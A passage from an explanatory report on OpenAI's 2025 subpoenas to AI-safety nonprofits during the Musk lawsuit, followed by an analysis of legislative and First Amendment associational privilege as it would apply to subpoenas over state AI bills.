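Encode had taken a position in the case, so it could expect some questions about its links to Musk, but filing an amicus brief didn't make it a party. Page called it "highly unusual" to subpoena a nonprofit for filing such a brief, and noted that Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. Timothy Lee, a journalist, wrote that in twenty years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. Neither Page nor Lee had surveyed court records, and Page had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups, but Kwon gave no example of another company doing the same.

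The brief also can't be the reason OpenAI subpoenaed groups that hadn't filed one. For those groups, Kwon cited their public criticism of the restructuring. Many people opposed the restructuring for reasons unrelated to Musk, so the groups' opposition was weak evidence of a secret alliance with him. Johnston replied that his group, The Midas Project, was 19 months old and had publicly criticized Musk's company xAI. It had also taken in less than $75,000 the year before, and Johnston joked that if Musk was the donor, he was being very thrifty.

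OpenAI's interest in Encode's funding is easier to defend. Page said that Encode's brief already included funding information, but a statement about who paid for a brief doesn't necessarily name everyone who supports the organization. A wealthy donor can also give through an intermediary, but request 4 already covered money that Musk had given "directly or indirectly." The full donor list would mainly have added people with no connection to him. Kwon also wanted to know whether any competitor was funding Encode, but that had little to do with the counterclaims against Musk.

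The subject of request 7 mattered more than its demand for "all" of Encode's documents on SB 53. Lawyers commonly ask for too much and then negotiate, but even a request for some of the documents would have been about a bill that wasn't at issue in the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers asked only about Musk's role in the open letter, and they could have limited the SB 53 request in the same way.

Kwon's first post also undercuts his claim that SB 53 wasn't the focus. In it, he said that OpenAI had been asking for some time who was funding Encode's efforts on "both this lawsuit and SB53." This shows that OpenAI was also interested in Encode's legislative work, though not that it wanted to stop the bill.

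James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how Musk's supposed funding of the nonprofits was relevant to the case at all. He thought such requests might be appropriate between two huge companies but were oppressive against small nonprofits, which would have to pay lawyers even to fight them. His point partly answers Seilie, because although a day of questioning would have been worse for Calvin, searching through every message about SB 53 was still a heavy demand on an organization with three full-time employees.

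Nobody outside OpenAI and its law firm knows why they wrote request 7 as they did. Calvin believes the company used the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Lee thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and not supervised them closely. If so, Kwon could have said that the lawyers had gone too far, but he defended the subpoenas instead. OpenAI may well have suspected Musk's involvement, which would explain most of the list, but not why the company needed Encode's messages about SB 53 that had nothing to do with him.

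### An objection from inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticized the subpoenas the day Calvin described them. He wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Achiam, speaking for himself, agreed with part of the company's case. He said Musk was "certainly out to get us," but that OpenAI had plenty of public material to fight him with and many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53. He warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one" and compared the episode to an earlier scandal over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company. OpenAI had dropped those agreements after an outcry.

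He took no position on SB 53 and didn't say the subpoenas were unlawful. But he had no obvious reason to want OpenAI to look bad, so his criticism is harder to dismiss than that of a group campaigning against the company.

### How the recipients and the court responded

Encode's lawyers sent OpenAI written objections. According to Kwon, they said some of the requested documents didn't exist and refused to respond to other requests. Calvin had said publicly that Encode had not communicated with Musk or received money from him, so the lawyers were presumably denying that documents about Musk existed and refusing the requests on other subjects.

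Under the federal rules, a written objection generally suspends the duty to hand over documents until the other side gets a court order. OpenAI could therefore have filed a motion to compel, asking a judge to enforce the subpoena, but no such motion against Encode has come to light. Calvin said in October that OpenAI had never replied to the objection. Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," after describing the exchanges between the lawyers as civil.

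If lawyers normally narrow broad requests by negotiating, OpenAI's silence after the objection is hard to reconcile with Kwon's defense. He didn't describe any narrower request the company had offered. But because OpenAI didn't respond, Encode kept its files, and a company determined to get them would probably have gone to court.

Johnston also avoided producing everything that OpenAI had asked for, at least as of October. He did have trouble getting insurance afterwards.

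In a related dispute, the court limited some of OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI had asked Meta for documents on any bid for OpenAI. Meta called the request "overly burdensome" and said OpenAI should get them from those who had joined the bid, Fortune (2025) reported. Musk's lawyers said OpenAI's "expansive discovery" was irrelevant to the current phase of the case, according to Malay Mail (2025).

In late August, a magistrate judge, who handles pretrial disputes for the trial judge, blocked further discovery on Musk's buy offer and on any involvement by Meta and Zuckerberg. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that those subjects would have to wait. The judge had earlier allowed OpenAI to pursue some of them but, according to Field, was reconsidering because of the "scope of the discovery and potential discovery" that the company was trying to "drive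 through this opening."

Calvin and thezvi both treated the order as a rebuke of OpenAI's conduct, and it was, but it didn't decide whether OpenAI could demand documents about SB 53. The order bore most directly on the request to Encode about bids for OpenAI and on parts of the requests about Meta. It postponed those subjects but didn't rule them out for good.

Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, which lists the publication's coverage of the case from August 2025 to February 2026, shows no ruling on the subpoenas to the nonprofits. News coverage can miss a minor order, but the list includes several disputes over evidence. In October, for example, the magistrate judge let Musk serve a subpoena by FedEx on a former OpenAI interim chief executive, after process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to reach her in person. Musk's side was also pursuing non-parties aggressively, and it went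 to a judge when one resisted.

### The trial in 2026

OpenAI finalized its restructuring in October 2025, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Musk's case went to trial the following April.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jurors didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

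The verdict doesn't settle the argument over the subpoenas. The jury decided the case on timing, so it did not need to consider OpenAI's other defenses. One was that Musk had himself acted wrongfully by hiring away OpenAI's employees to build a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That defense did not concern nonprofits. OpenAI has not published evidence that Musk funded Encode or had any part in writing SB 53.

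### Complaints to the state ethics commission

In July 2025, OpenAI also filed a complaint against the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, the group behind AB 501. The complaint went to California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's rules on lobbying and campaign disclosure. OpenAI had already tried to subpoena the coalition about its funding, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025).

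In its complaint to the commission, OpenAI alleged that the coalition might have invented its leaders' identities and had failed to report what it spent lobbying for the bill, ChainCatcher reported. The commission has not publicly announced a result. Before OpenAI complained, legislators had already amended AB 501 to no longer threaten the restructuring, so the complaint can't have caused the change.

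If the coalition did hide its lobbying, the public had a legitimate interest in knowing. An ethics complaint was a more suitable way to find out than a subpoena in a private lawsuit, because the commission could investigate whether someone had broken the disclosure rules without giving OpenAI a critic's files. But a complaint can do political damage, since the accusation makes news long before anyone rules on it.

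The second complaint, in early 2026, concerned two ballot measures by Alexander Oldham, an East Bay resident with no background in campaigning. In California, citizens can put a proposed law to voters if they collect enough signatures. According to Ballotpedia, Oldham's measures would have created two state commissions, one with the power to license AI companies. The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity filed a separate measure that would have let a new state board reverse OpenAI's restructuring.

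OpenAI looked into who Oldham was. SFist's *East Bay man scraps ballot measures due to pressure from OpenAI* (2026) reported that his stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic and that his mother was a friend of Guy Ravine and had invested in him. Ravine is an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark fight with OpenAI. These connections made OpenAI's questions understandable, but they don't show that Anthropic or Ravine paid for the measures or helped write them.

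Oldham had dropped both measures by early March and said he had been naive. SFist attributed his decision to pressure from OpenAI, and it was the clearest result of the company's legal moves against its critics. But the measures were already unlikely to reach voters. Each needed 546,651 valid signatures by August 3, according to the California Secretary of State, and Oldham told Politico he had never intended a serious campaign. As with the coalition, there is no public record of the commission finding a violation.

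### Whether anyone has subpoenaed a legislator

As of early December 2026, no legislator or legislative aide is publicly known to have received a subpoena over a state AI safety bill. The recipients Field identified were all nonprofits or people who worked for them. xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law might have led to demands for legislators' files, but it stopped before discovery.

There could be other subpoenas, because recipients don't have to announce them. Calvin didn't publish the SB 53 request for about two months, and a legislator negotiating a bill might have the same reason to keep quiet. OpenAI also didn't need to subpoena Wiener to ask for his emails with Encode, because Encode had copies.

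## Can legislators and their staff be forced to hand over drafts and emails?

If OpenAI had subpoenaed Senator Wiener for his emails with Encode, he could have claimed legislative privilege, and a federal court in California would probably have let him withhold most of them. Courts usually refuse to make legislators hand over drafts or messages about a bill in a civil lawsuit. But judges disagree about how strong a reason the other side needs to overcome the privilege, and about whether legislators lose it by sharing a document with an outsider.

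### Immunity from suit and the privilege to withhold

Legislative immunity protects legislators from lawsuits over legislative acts, and legislative privilege lets them withhold evidence about those acts. Some judges use "privilege" for both protections, which makes the case law harder to follow.

The leading case on state legislators' immunity, *Tenney v. Brandhove* (1951), came from California. William Brandhove had asked the legislature to stop funding a committee on "un-American" activities, led by Senator Jack Tenney. The committee summoned him to a hearing, where he refused to testify. He then sued its members, claiming they had held the hearing to intimidate him. The Supreme Court ruled for the members. It held that when Congress let people sue state officials for violating their civil rights, it hadn't meant to abolish legislators' traditional immunity. The alleged motive made no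 difference, because immunity would be worth little if legislators had to go through a trial in which a jury guessed at their motives.

*Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998) extended the same immunity to local officials. Janet Scott-Harris headed a city department in Fall River, Massachusetts, and had filed disciplinary charges against a worker accused of using racial slurs. The city then eliminated her department, and she sued the mayor and a council member, among others. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the two officials were immune, because proposing a budget, voting for it and signing it are legislative acts whatever the motive. An AI company therefore couldn't win damages from a bill's author by proving that the author acted out of spite.

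### Where the protection comes from

New York's constitution provides that "for any speech or debate in either house," members of the legislature "shall not be questioned in any other place." The wording closely follows the clause that protects members of Congress, which derives from the English Bill of Rights of 1689. Parliament wanted to stop monarchs from using the courts to punish its members for what they said in its proceedings. Forty-three states have such a clause, according to *Intervenor-Appellee's Response Brief* (Knudsen, Corrigan and Mead, 2025), which was written for a Montana senator who was resisting a subpoena.

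California's constitution has no speech or debate clause, but the state's courts have developed a rule against asking legislators about their reasoning. In *County of Los Angeles v. Superior Court* (1975), the California Supreme Court refused to let challengers of a county pay ordinance question the supervisors about why they had voted for it. A state appeals court applied the rule against a San Jose card room in *Sutter's Place v. Superior Court* (2008). The rule clearly covers an email in which a senator explains a vote, but it is less clear whether a California court would apply it to an email that only passes on facts.

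California legislators also have narrower protections. The state constitution exempts them from civil process during a session and for five days before and after it, which can delay a demand for documents. A state statute also makes each member a client of the Office of Legislative Counsel, which gives members a separate basis for withholding the office's drafts and advice.

State rules like these usually don't control a federal lawsuit against a state AI law. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal judge deciding a claim based on federal law applies federal common law, the rules judges have built up from earlier decisions. xAI's claims against Colorado relied on the US Constitution, so Senator Rodriguez would have needed the federal version of the privilege if xAI had subpoenaed him. A state can't strengthen that version by statute. Texas law already makes private communications about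 legislation among legislators and their employees confidential, and SB 1433, a 2025 Texas bill, also dealt with legislative privilege, but neither could bind a federal judge in such a case.

### Legislative acts, aides and crimes

Immunity and privilege cover only legislative acts, which include drafting a bill, gathering facts for it, negotiating amendments, writing a committee report and voting. Courts have long read speech-or-debate clauses to cover this work as well as floor speeches. A Massachusetts judge explained in 1808 that the protection exists for the public's benefit, so that representatives can do their jobs without fear of prosecution or lawsuits.

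Legislative privilege generally doesn't cover press statements or campaigning. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), a scientist sued US Senator William Proxmire for mocking his federally funded research as a waste of money. The Supreme Court held that Proxmire's Senate speech was immune but that his press release and newsletters weren't, even though their content was much the same. Telling voters about a bill may be useful and politically necessary, but the Senate doesn't have to do it to pass the bill.

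Aides share a legislator's protection when they do legislative work. *Gravel v. United States* (1972) arose after Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and a grand jury subpoenaed his aide Leonard Rodberg. The Supreme Court held that Rodberg couldn't be made to testify about anything that would have been a legislative act if Gravel had done it himself, because a modern legislator can't work without assistants. The Court did not extend that protection to arranging for a private publisher to print the papers. An aide who rewrites a bill's incident-reporting deadline would therefore be protected for that draft, but not for a press release about it.

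Neither protection exempts state legislators from criminal law. In *United States v. Gillock* (1980), a Tennessee state senator charged with taking bribes tried to keep evidence of his legislative acts out of his federal trial, as a member of Congress could have done. The Supreme Court refused because the federal government's interest in enforcing its criminal laws outweighed the benefit to the state legislature. State prosecutors can bring cases too. *Judge says legislative immunity doesn't shield Ellsworth from prosecution* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Jason Ellsworth, a former president of the Montana Senate, was charged with official misconduct for awarding two no-bid state contracts to a longtime friend.

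*Gillock* left open whether a civil lawsuit by the federal government is important enough to overcome the privilege, and the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question. The Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force could argue that it is. Private companies would have a harder time relying on *Gillock*, because it was a bribery case.

### What federal appeals courts have decided

The Supreme Court has never said exactly when a state legislator must produce documents in a civil case. In *Arlington Heights*, its 1977 decision on proving discriminatory purpose, it said that officials might have to testify about their purpose in some "extraordinary instances," but that privilege would often bar their testimony even then. Lower courts have since disagreed about what "extraordinary instances" means.

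| Case | What the challengers wanted | What the appeals court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *In re Hubbard* (Eleventh Circuit, 2015) | Files from Alabama officials about limits on payroll deductions, which a teachers' organization called political retaliation | Quashed the subpoenas. The claim attacked the officials' private motives for an otherwise valid law |
| *Lee v. City of Los Angeles* (Ninth Circuit, 2018) | Testimony from city officials about whether they drew council districts by race | Upheld the refusal to allow questioning, although it recognized that the allegations were serious |
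| *American Trucking Associations v. Alviti* (First Circuit, 2021) | Evidence of why Rhode Island charged certain tolls only to large trucks | Blocked the demands on state officials. The challengers could make most of their case from the tolls' effects |
| *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott* (Fifth Circuit, 2023) | Texas legislators' documents about an election law, including some shared with outsiders | Protected the documents, and held that sharing them hadn't ended the privilege |
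| *In re North Dakota Legislative Assembly* (Eighth Circuit, 2023) | Documents and testimony from legislators and an aide about a district map that two tribes had challenged | Ordered the subpoenas quashed |

The Supreme Court vacated the North Dakota ruling as moot in 2024 without deciding whether it was correct, so it no longer binds anyone, though lawyers still quote its reasoning. The other four rulings were still good law when Knudsen and his colleagues cited them in August 2025.

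These courts don't all use the same test. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits came close to treating the privilege as absolute in private civil lawsuits. The First Circuit assumed that an important enough federal interest might overcome the privilege, then found that the truckers had too little need for the evidence. The Ninth Circuit describes the privilege as qualified, meaning it can be overcome, but in *Lee* it refused to create an exception for every case about the government's intent.

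Some trial judges weigh five factors listed in *Bethune-Hill v. Virginia State Board of Elections* (2015), a dispute over state legislative districts: how relevant the evidence is, whether the challenger can get it elsewhere, how serious the case is, what part the government played, and how far disclosure would defeat the purpose of the privilege. A federal judge in New York used almost the same list in 2025 in DoorDash's lawsuit against New York City.

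The challengers lost all five appeals in the table, and judges who weigh the factors often uphold the privilege too, so the choice of test may affect outcomes less than it appears to. But a legislator can't count on winning when judges weigh the factors, because the result depends on the details of someone else's lawsuit.

### The subpoena to Barbara Ehardt

In 2023, Idaho made it a crime for an adult to help a pregnant minor get an abortion by recruiting, harboring or transporting her within the state, if the adult intends to hide the abortion from her parents. Lourdes Matsumoto and two advocacy groups challenged the law in federal court. They argued, among other things, that it violated the right to travel between states. To win on that claim, they had to show that one purpose of the law was to deter such travel.

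On November 30, 2025, they served a subpoena on Representative Barbara Ehardt, a co-sponsor of the law who wasn't a party to the case. It sought testimony and twelve categories of documents, including communications with outside groups.

Ehardt's lawyers came from the office of Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, who was also the defendant. In *Reply in Support of Non-Party Idaho State Representative Barbara Ehardt's Motion*, Labrador, Craig and Myers (2025) argued that the privilege was absolute or nearly so. They wrote that if it gave way whenever a legislator's intent mattered, it would offer little protection in any constitutional case. They also complained that the challengers had subpoenaed only two of the seven outside organizations and people of interest to them, and had set Ehardt a deadline less than a month before the legislative session began.

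Magistrate Judge Debora Grasham of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quashed the subpoena in her *Order on Motion to Quash* (2026). She rejected the argument that the privilege was absolute and weighed the five factors. Some of the documents were relevant, and the right to travel was important enough to favor disclosure. Ehardt's role didn't help either side much, because she had helped pass the law but was not being sued. Grasham quashed the subpoena because the challengers had other sources of evidence, and because making a sitting legislator search her files and testify was the kind of interference the privilege is meant to prevent.

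The challengers had argued that Ehardt waived the privilege over anything she had shared with outsiders. Grasham disagreed, holding that the privilege covers messages with third parties as long as they were part of formulating legislation. She also refused to make the challengers pay Ehardt's legal expenses, since they had acted in good faith. A legislator who defeats a subpoena may therefore not recover the legal expenses from the other side.

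Grasham's reasoning about other evidence is the weakest part of the decision. She noted that the court had already ordered an outside organization to produce documents, but that organization was still resisting. In April 2026, the same court struck down, on First Amendment grounds, a subpoena for Right to Life of Idaho's communications with legislators, according to a press release from the group's lawyer, *Idaho's Federal Court Strikes Down Subpoena Targeting Pro-Life Group's Protected Speech* (Bopp, 2026). The challengers still had the bill's public record, but they had lost another way to get the private messages.

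### The subpoena to Keith Regier

In 2023, Montana legislators redrew the five districts for the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. State Senator Keith Regier sponsored the bill and the amendment that set the final map. Montana Conservation Voters, an advocacy group, and several individuals sued in state court, claiming that the map discriminated against voters because of their political beliefs. They subpoenaed Regier for a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) and for his documents about the map.

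In *Opinion and Order on Motion to Quash* (2024), Judge Christopher Abbott held that the speech-or-debate clause in Montana's constitution gives legislators an absolute privilege against testifying about their legislative acts. He canceled the deposition without weighing how badly the challengers needed it.

Whether Regier had to produce documents was a harder question, because the US Supreme Court had never decided whether even members of Congress have a privilege against doing so, and Montana's constitution gives the public a right to examine government records. Abbott took a middle position, allowing Regier to withhold nonpublic documents that would reveal his deliberations or motives. The judge pointed out that a deposition normally lasts one day, while document searches account for most of the work and expense in modern lawsuits.

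He applied this to Regier's messages according to who had received them:

- Regier could withhold messages with lobbyists, constituents and interest groups. Legislators have to consult such people, Abbott reasoned, and a list of those Regier consulted would itself reveal some of his thinking.
- Regier couldn't use the privilege to withhold messages with the Public Service Commission, other executive offices or local officials. Their inboxes are open to public records requests, and the privilege exists partly to keep the executive branch out of a legislator's deliberations.

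The exception for executive officials would matter for AI bills because a governor's aides often negotiate the final amendments, as they did with SB 53. Under a rule like Abbott's, emails from those negotiations could be the easiest to get. Federal courts and other states don't have to follow his reasoning.

Montana Public Radio's *Lawmakers can decide if their communication with lobbyists is public, judge rules* (2024) emphasized that, under the order, the privilege belongs to each legislator, who can give it up. The challengers appealed, and Citizen Portal reported in February 2026 that Regier's lawyer asked the Montana Supreme Court during arguments to uphold the decision.

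### Copies in other hands

A successful motion to quash protects a legislator's own files but may do little to protect copies held by others. Grasham wrote that the outside groups in the Idaho case didn't share Ehardt's legislative privilege, because the privilege attaches to the legislator and not to the information. An advocacy group holding the same emails would have to rely on its own rights, mainly under the First Amendment.

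Other judges have gone further to protect legislators' communications with outsiders. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona at first left open whether the privilege applies when an outsider is subpoenaed for messages with legislators. In 2024, according to Labrador and his colleagues, the court applied the privilege to such a subpoena and refused to make lobbyists hand over their communications. If other courts adopted that view, OpenAI couldn't get around a senator's privilege by asking Encode for the same emails.

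Some people who write legislation under contract claim legislative privilege. Paul Mitchell, a political consultant, drew the congressional map that California voters approved in 2025. When challengers questioned him, his lawyer invoked the privilege dozens of times and told him not to answer, according to *Order re motion to compel testimony of Paul Mitchell* (2025). A hired consultant can at least argue that, like Gravel's aide, he was doing work a legislator had given him. That argument is weaker for an independent group that brings its own bill to a senator.

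Legislators can also lose the privilege through what they do in court. Labrador and his colleagues described two Arizona cases. In one, legislators had voluntarily joined a lawsuit and put their intent at issue. In the other, legislators waived the privilege by complying with a discovery order. A bill's author who wants to help the attorney general defend an AI law can therefore expect questions about the bill. Publicly repeating the contents of a private message can also waive the privilege, although in Montana statements made in legislative proceedings don't count as a waiver.

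People can also seek drafts and emails through public records laws. Montana's legislative staff keep a "junque file" for each bill, with drafts, background material and correspondence between legislators and the staff who draft it. A different Montana judge, identified only as Kutzman in Kiowa County Press' *Montana judge says legislative 'junque' files are public records*, ordered those files opened to the public. He saw no conflict with Abbott's ruling, because asking to read a file kept at public expense is different from cross-examining a senator. The legislature's lawyers had taken a more protective view. Coles (2025), in *Litigation Update for Saslav v. Howe*, noted that Abbott had specifically mentioned staff as holding protected documents.

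In Montana, someone might get an early draft of an AI bill through a public records request to the legislature's staff, even after failing to subpoena it from its author. But California's Legislative Open Records Act generally exempts preliminary drafts and legislators' correspondence from public records requests.

### How the rules would apply to an AI bill

Suppose an AI company sues in federal court to block a state law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks. The company claims that the law compels speech and that legislators wrote it to favor a local competitor. It subpoenas an aide's drafts, the bill author's text messages with an advocate, and the office's recording of a newspaper interview in which the author criticized the company.

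| What the company wants | A court that treats the privilege as nearly absolute | A court that weighs the five factors |
|---|---|---|
| The aide's drafts | The aide keeps them | The aide probably keeps them, unless the company shows an unusual need for evidence of intent |
| The author's texts with the advocate | The author keeps those about writing or passing the bill | Uncertain. An approach like Grasham's protects them, but some judges treat sharing with outsiders as a waiver |
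| The recording of the interview | The company can get it if it is relevant | The company can get it if it is relevant |

The compelled-speech claim would give the company little reason to request drafts and emails, because a judge can decide that claim from the law's wording. The company would have stronger grounds under its claim about the competitor, which depends partly on why legislators acted. Even then, *Alviti* suggests that a court would look first at whether the law actually disadvantages companies from other states.

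Even if the company showed that intent was relevant, a court might learn little from the drafts. An aide may have written a clause as an opening offer, or copied it from a lobbyist's letter to see how it would look. Text messages are usually more revealing. A message reading "this will finally hurt them" would be embarrassing and might be useful evidence, but it would show only what one legislator wanted.

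A court's ruling on the texts would also be the hardest to predict. Federal judges in New York have disagreed with the view that legislators can share messages with outsiders and keep the privilege. In *Favors v. Cuomo* (2012), a redistricting case, a federal court there treated such messages as not privileged. A New York legislator texting an advocate about the RAISE Act would therefore have been less certain whether the privilege applied than one in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit has ruled on the question.

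The interview isn't a legislative act, and the company could quote the published article. But lawyers for the bill's author could object if the company tried to use the interview as an excuse to ask wider questions about why the bill contained a particular clause.

### The objection from civil-rights cases

Civil-rights lawyers object that the privilege blocks access to the evidence they most need. Legislators who want to discriminate rarely say so, and a law can be neutral on its face. The best proof of intent may be a private email, but the sender can refuse to produce it.

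The ruling that followed the Regier order supports the objection. Abbott found the utility map constitutional because legislators hadn't intended the advantage it gave Republicans, according to Montana Public Radio's *Judge rules PSC election maps are constitutional, despite favoring Republicans* (2025). KPAX quoted him as noting that Regier had said "publicly and multiple times" that he hadn't consulted partisan data. The challengers had been trying to test that statement, but the privilege let Regier explain himself in committee and then refuse to answer questions about the explanation. Abbott acknowledged that the privilege makes gerrymandering claims harder to prove.

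Defenders of the privilege reply that an exception for claims about motive would leave very little of it, because lawyers can add such a claim to many lawsuits. Legislators would spend their time searching their inboxes for documents demanded by opponents who had lost the vote. They would also put less in writing, which would make bills worse and leave future plaintiffs with nothing to find. Defenders add that courts have other evidence of intent. In the Montana case, the challengers had hearing records, the junque file and an expert's statistical analysis of the map.

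Abbott added that Regier was only one of the 95 legislators who voted for the bill, so his private reasons couldn't establish everyone else's. That is a good reason not to treat a single email as conclusive, but a weaker reason to exclude it, particularly when its writer drew the map.

The reply works better against an AI company than against a voter who says that legislators discriminated by race. The company can usually attack a safety law's wording or effects, while the voter may have no case without proof of the legislators' purpose. A court applying the five factors can therefore give the voter's claim more weight. But a bill author writing to an advocate can't know which kind of plaintiff will later ask for the message.

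## What protects outside groups that help write a bill?

An outside group can't claim legislative privilege for itself, even if it wrote most of a bill. It relies instead on associational privilege, a First Amendment protection against forced disclosure of a group's members, donors or internal strategy. It also relies on the ordinary limits on what anyone can demand from a non-party. Judges have used both to stop broad demands for advocacy groups' files about legislation. Messages a group sent to legislators are harder to protect than its internal messages.

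### When a legislator can protect a group's messages

Encode chose its own positions on SB 53 and could have dropped its support at any time, so a court would probably not treat it like one of Senator Wiener's aides.

Wiener might still have been able to assert the privilege over Encode's copies of their correspondence. In 2024, in a second ruling in *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, the Fifth Circuit let Texas legislators assert it over their communications with a county Republican official about an election bill. *Reply in Support of Second Motion* (Keenan, Bopp and Maughon, 2026) quotes the court as counting "private communications with advocacy groups" among legitimate legislative activities. The reply was written for Right to Life of Idaho, an anti-abortion group that was resisting a subpoena.

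This protection depends on the legislator objecting, because the group can't object on the legislator's behalf. A legislator who has retired, fallen out with the group or decided to publish the emails may not object. Courts also disagree about whether the privilege covers an outsider's copies, as the rulings in Idaho and Arizona show.

### How associational privilege works

The privilege comes from *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organization, from the state for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members and fined it $100,000 when it refused. The NAACP showed that members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. The NAACP had already admitted that it operated in Alabama, so the state had little need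 for the names of ordinary members. The US Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could keep those names secret.

The First Amendment privilege applies even in a lawsuit between private parties. The amendment restrains the government, so companies and private citizens can't normally violate it, but a subpoena has force only because a court, which is part of the government, will enforce it.

In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the Ninth Circuit set out a two-step test for such cases. Two couples challenging Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage, wanted internal messages from the campaign that had promoted it. The campaign first had to produce some evidence that disclosure would lead to harassment, drive away members or otherwise discourage people from taking part, but it didn't have to prove that this was certain.

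The couples then had to justify the demand. Under *Perry*, the information must be "highly relevant," a stricter standard than in ordinary discovery, and unavailable elsewhere. The request must also be carefully tailored, and the judge weighs the importance of the lawsuit against the harm to the group. The Ninth Circuit decided that the couples hadn't shown enough need for the campaign's private discussions, particularly since they could already get the messages it had sent to voters.

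The Supreme Court strengthened the protection for donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required about 60,000 charities a year to give its attorney general the names of their major donors. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud, but it rarely used them for that. The Court struck down the rule by 6 votes to 3. It held that a state must narrowly tailor such a demand to an important purpose, and it didn't require each charity to prove that its own donors had been threatened.

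*Bonta* helps a subpoenaed group show that disclosure could deter its supporters. But the case was about what Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *9-0 Supreme Court Again Recognizes Disclosure Harms the Freedom of Association* (2026) called "blanket disclosure." A party that asks one group about one donor who matters to a lawsuit can defend its request much more easily than California could.

The most recent Supreme Court decision, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, came on April 29, 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed donor information from a network of anti-abortion pregnancy centers. The Court held unanimously that the subpoena had injured the network before any court enforced it (Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, 2026). The network could therefore challenge the demand in federal court without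 waiting for a state court to order compliance (Ropes & Gray, *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge*, 2026).

The ruling settled whether the network could sue, so it matters most to groups that receive a demand from a state official. A group subpoenaed in a federal lawsuit can already object to a federal judge, but part of the Court's reasoning could help it too. According to the National Law Review, the Court made clear that a protective order, which limits who may see the documents, doesn't fully remove the burden on First Amendment rights. A company therefore can't answer every objection by promising that only its lawyers will read a group's files.

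### Donors, strategy and messages to legislators

Associational privilege is usually strongest for the names of donors and ordinary members. These people may have done nothing except support the group, and they can lose a job or a client if their names become public. A donor whose payments are at issue in the lawsuit has a weaker claim to secrecy.

Internal strategy can receive similar protection. *Perry* covered private discussions among the core group that worked out a campaign's strategy and messages. If Encode had shared its negotiating plan for SB 53 with the bill's two other sponsors, it would probably have had to show that all three sponsors were working as one core group for the plan to stay protected.

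Apple ran into this rule when it demanded documents from Match Group, the owner of Tinder, for its defense in lawsuits over its app store. Match had helped found the Coalition for App Fairness, an advocacy group, according to *Match Defends First Amendment Rights and Defeats Apple's Motion to Compel* by Hueston Hennigan, the firm that represented Match. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ruled in 2021 that the documents were irrelevant or that the requests were otherwise improper. He added that the First Amendment would have blocked most of the requests anyway, according to a later order in *Apple Inc. v. Match Group*. In his ruling, he asked "who in their right mind" would join an advocacy organization whose internal communications would go to its main opponent.

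The case closely resembles OpenAI's demand for Encode's files on SB 53, because in both a company asked for the internal papers of people lobbying against its interests. Hixson was also handling discovery in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). OpenAI's lawyers would have had reason to expect him to be skeptical, though a motion against Encode might have gone first to a court nearer Encode's office.

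Messages to outsiders get the least protection. A group can't keep a newsletter or a public letter secret, and judges are divided about private texts to a legislator. Some think a group gives up much of its claim to privacy when it lobbies a public official about a public matter. Keenan and colleagues argued that under *Perry*, protection depends on whether disclosure would discourage people from taking part, not on the kind of document. On that view, a private text suggesting an amendment can be protected.

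### Limits that apply to any non-party

A group may not need the First Amendment, because it can object that a request is irrelevant or disproportionate. The party that issued the subpoena has to show that the information is relevant. The judge decides whether the request is proportionate by considering how much is at stake, how much the information would help, and whether the cost of finding it outweighs the likely benefit.

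Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the party issuing a subpoena to take reasonable steps to avoid imposing undue burden or expense. A judge must cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden, but the person objecting has to show that burden. Calling the request "burdensome" usually isn't enough, so it helps to say how many documents it covers and who would have to read them.

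A judge can also refuse a request if the information is easier to get from someone else. If OpenAI wanted Musk's emails to a nonprofit, for example, it could ask Musk first, since he was a party to the lawsuit. It couldn't get Encode's internal notes on SB 53 that way, because Musk had no copies. But the lack of another source would help OpenAI only if the notes were relevant to the lawsuit.

### The Alabama subpoenas

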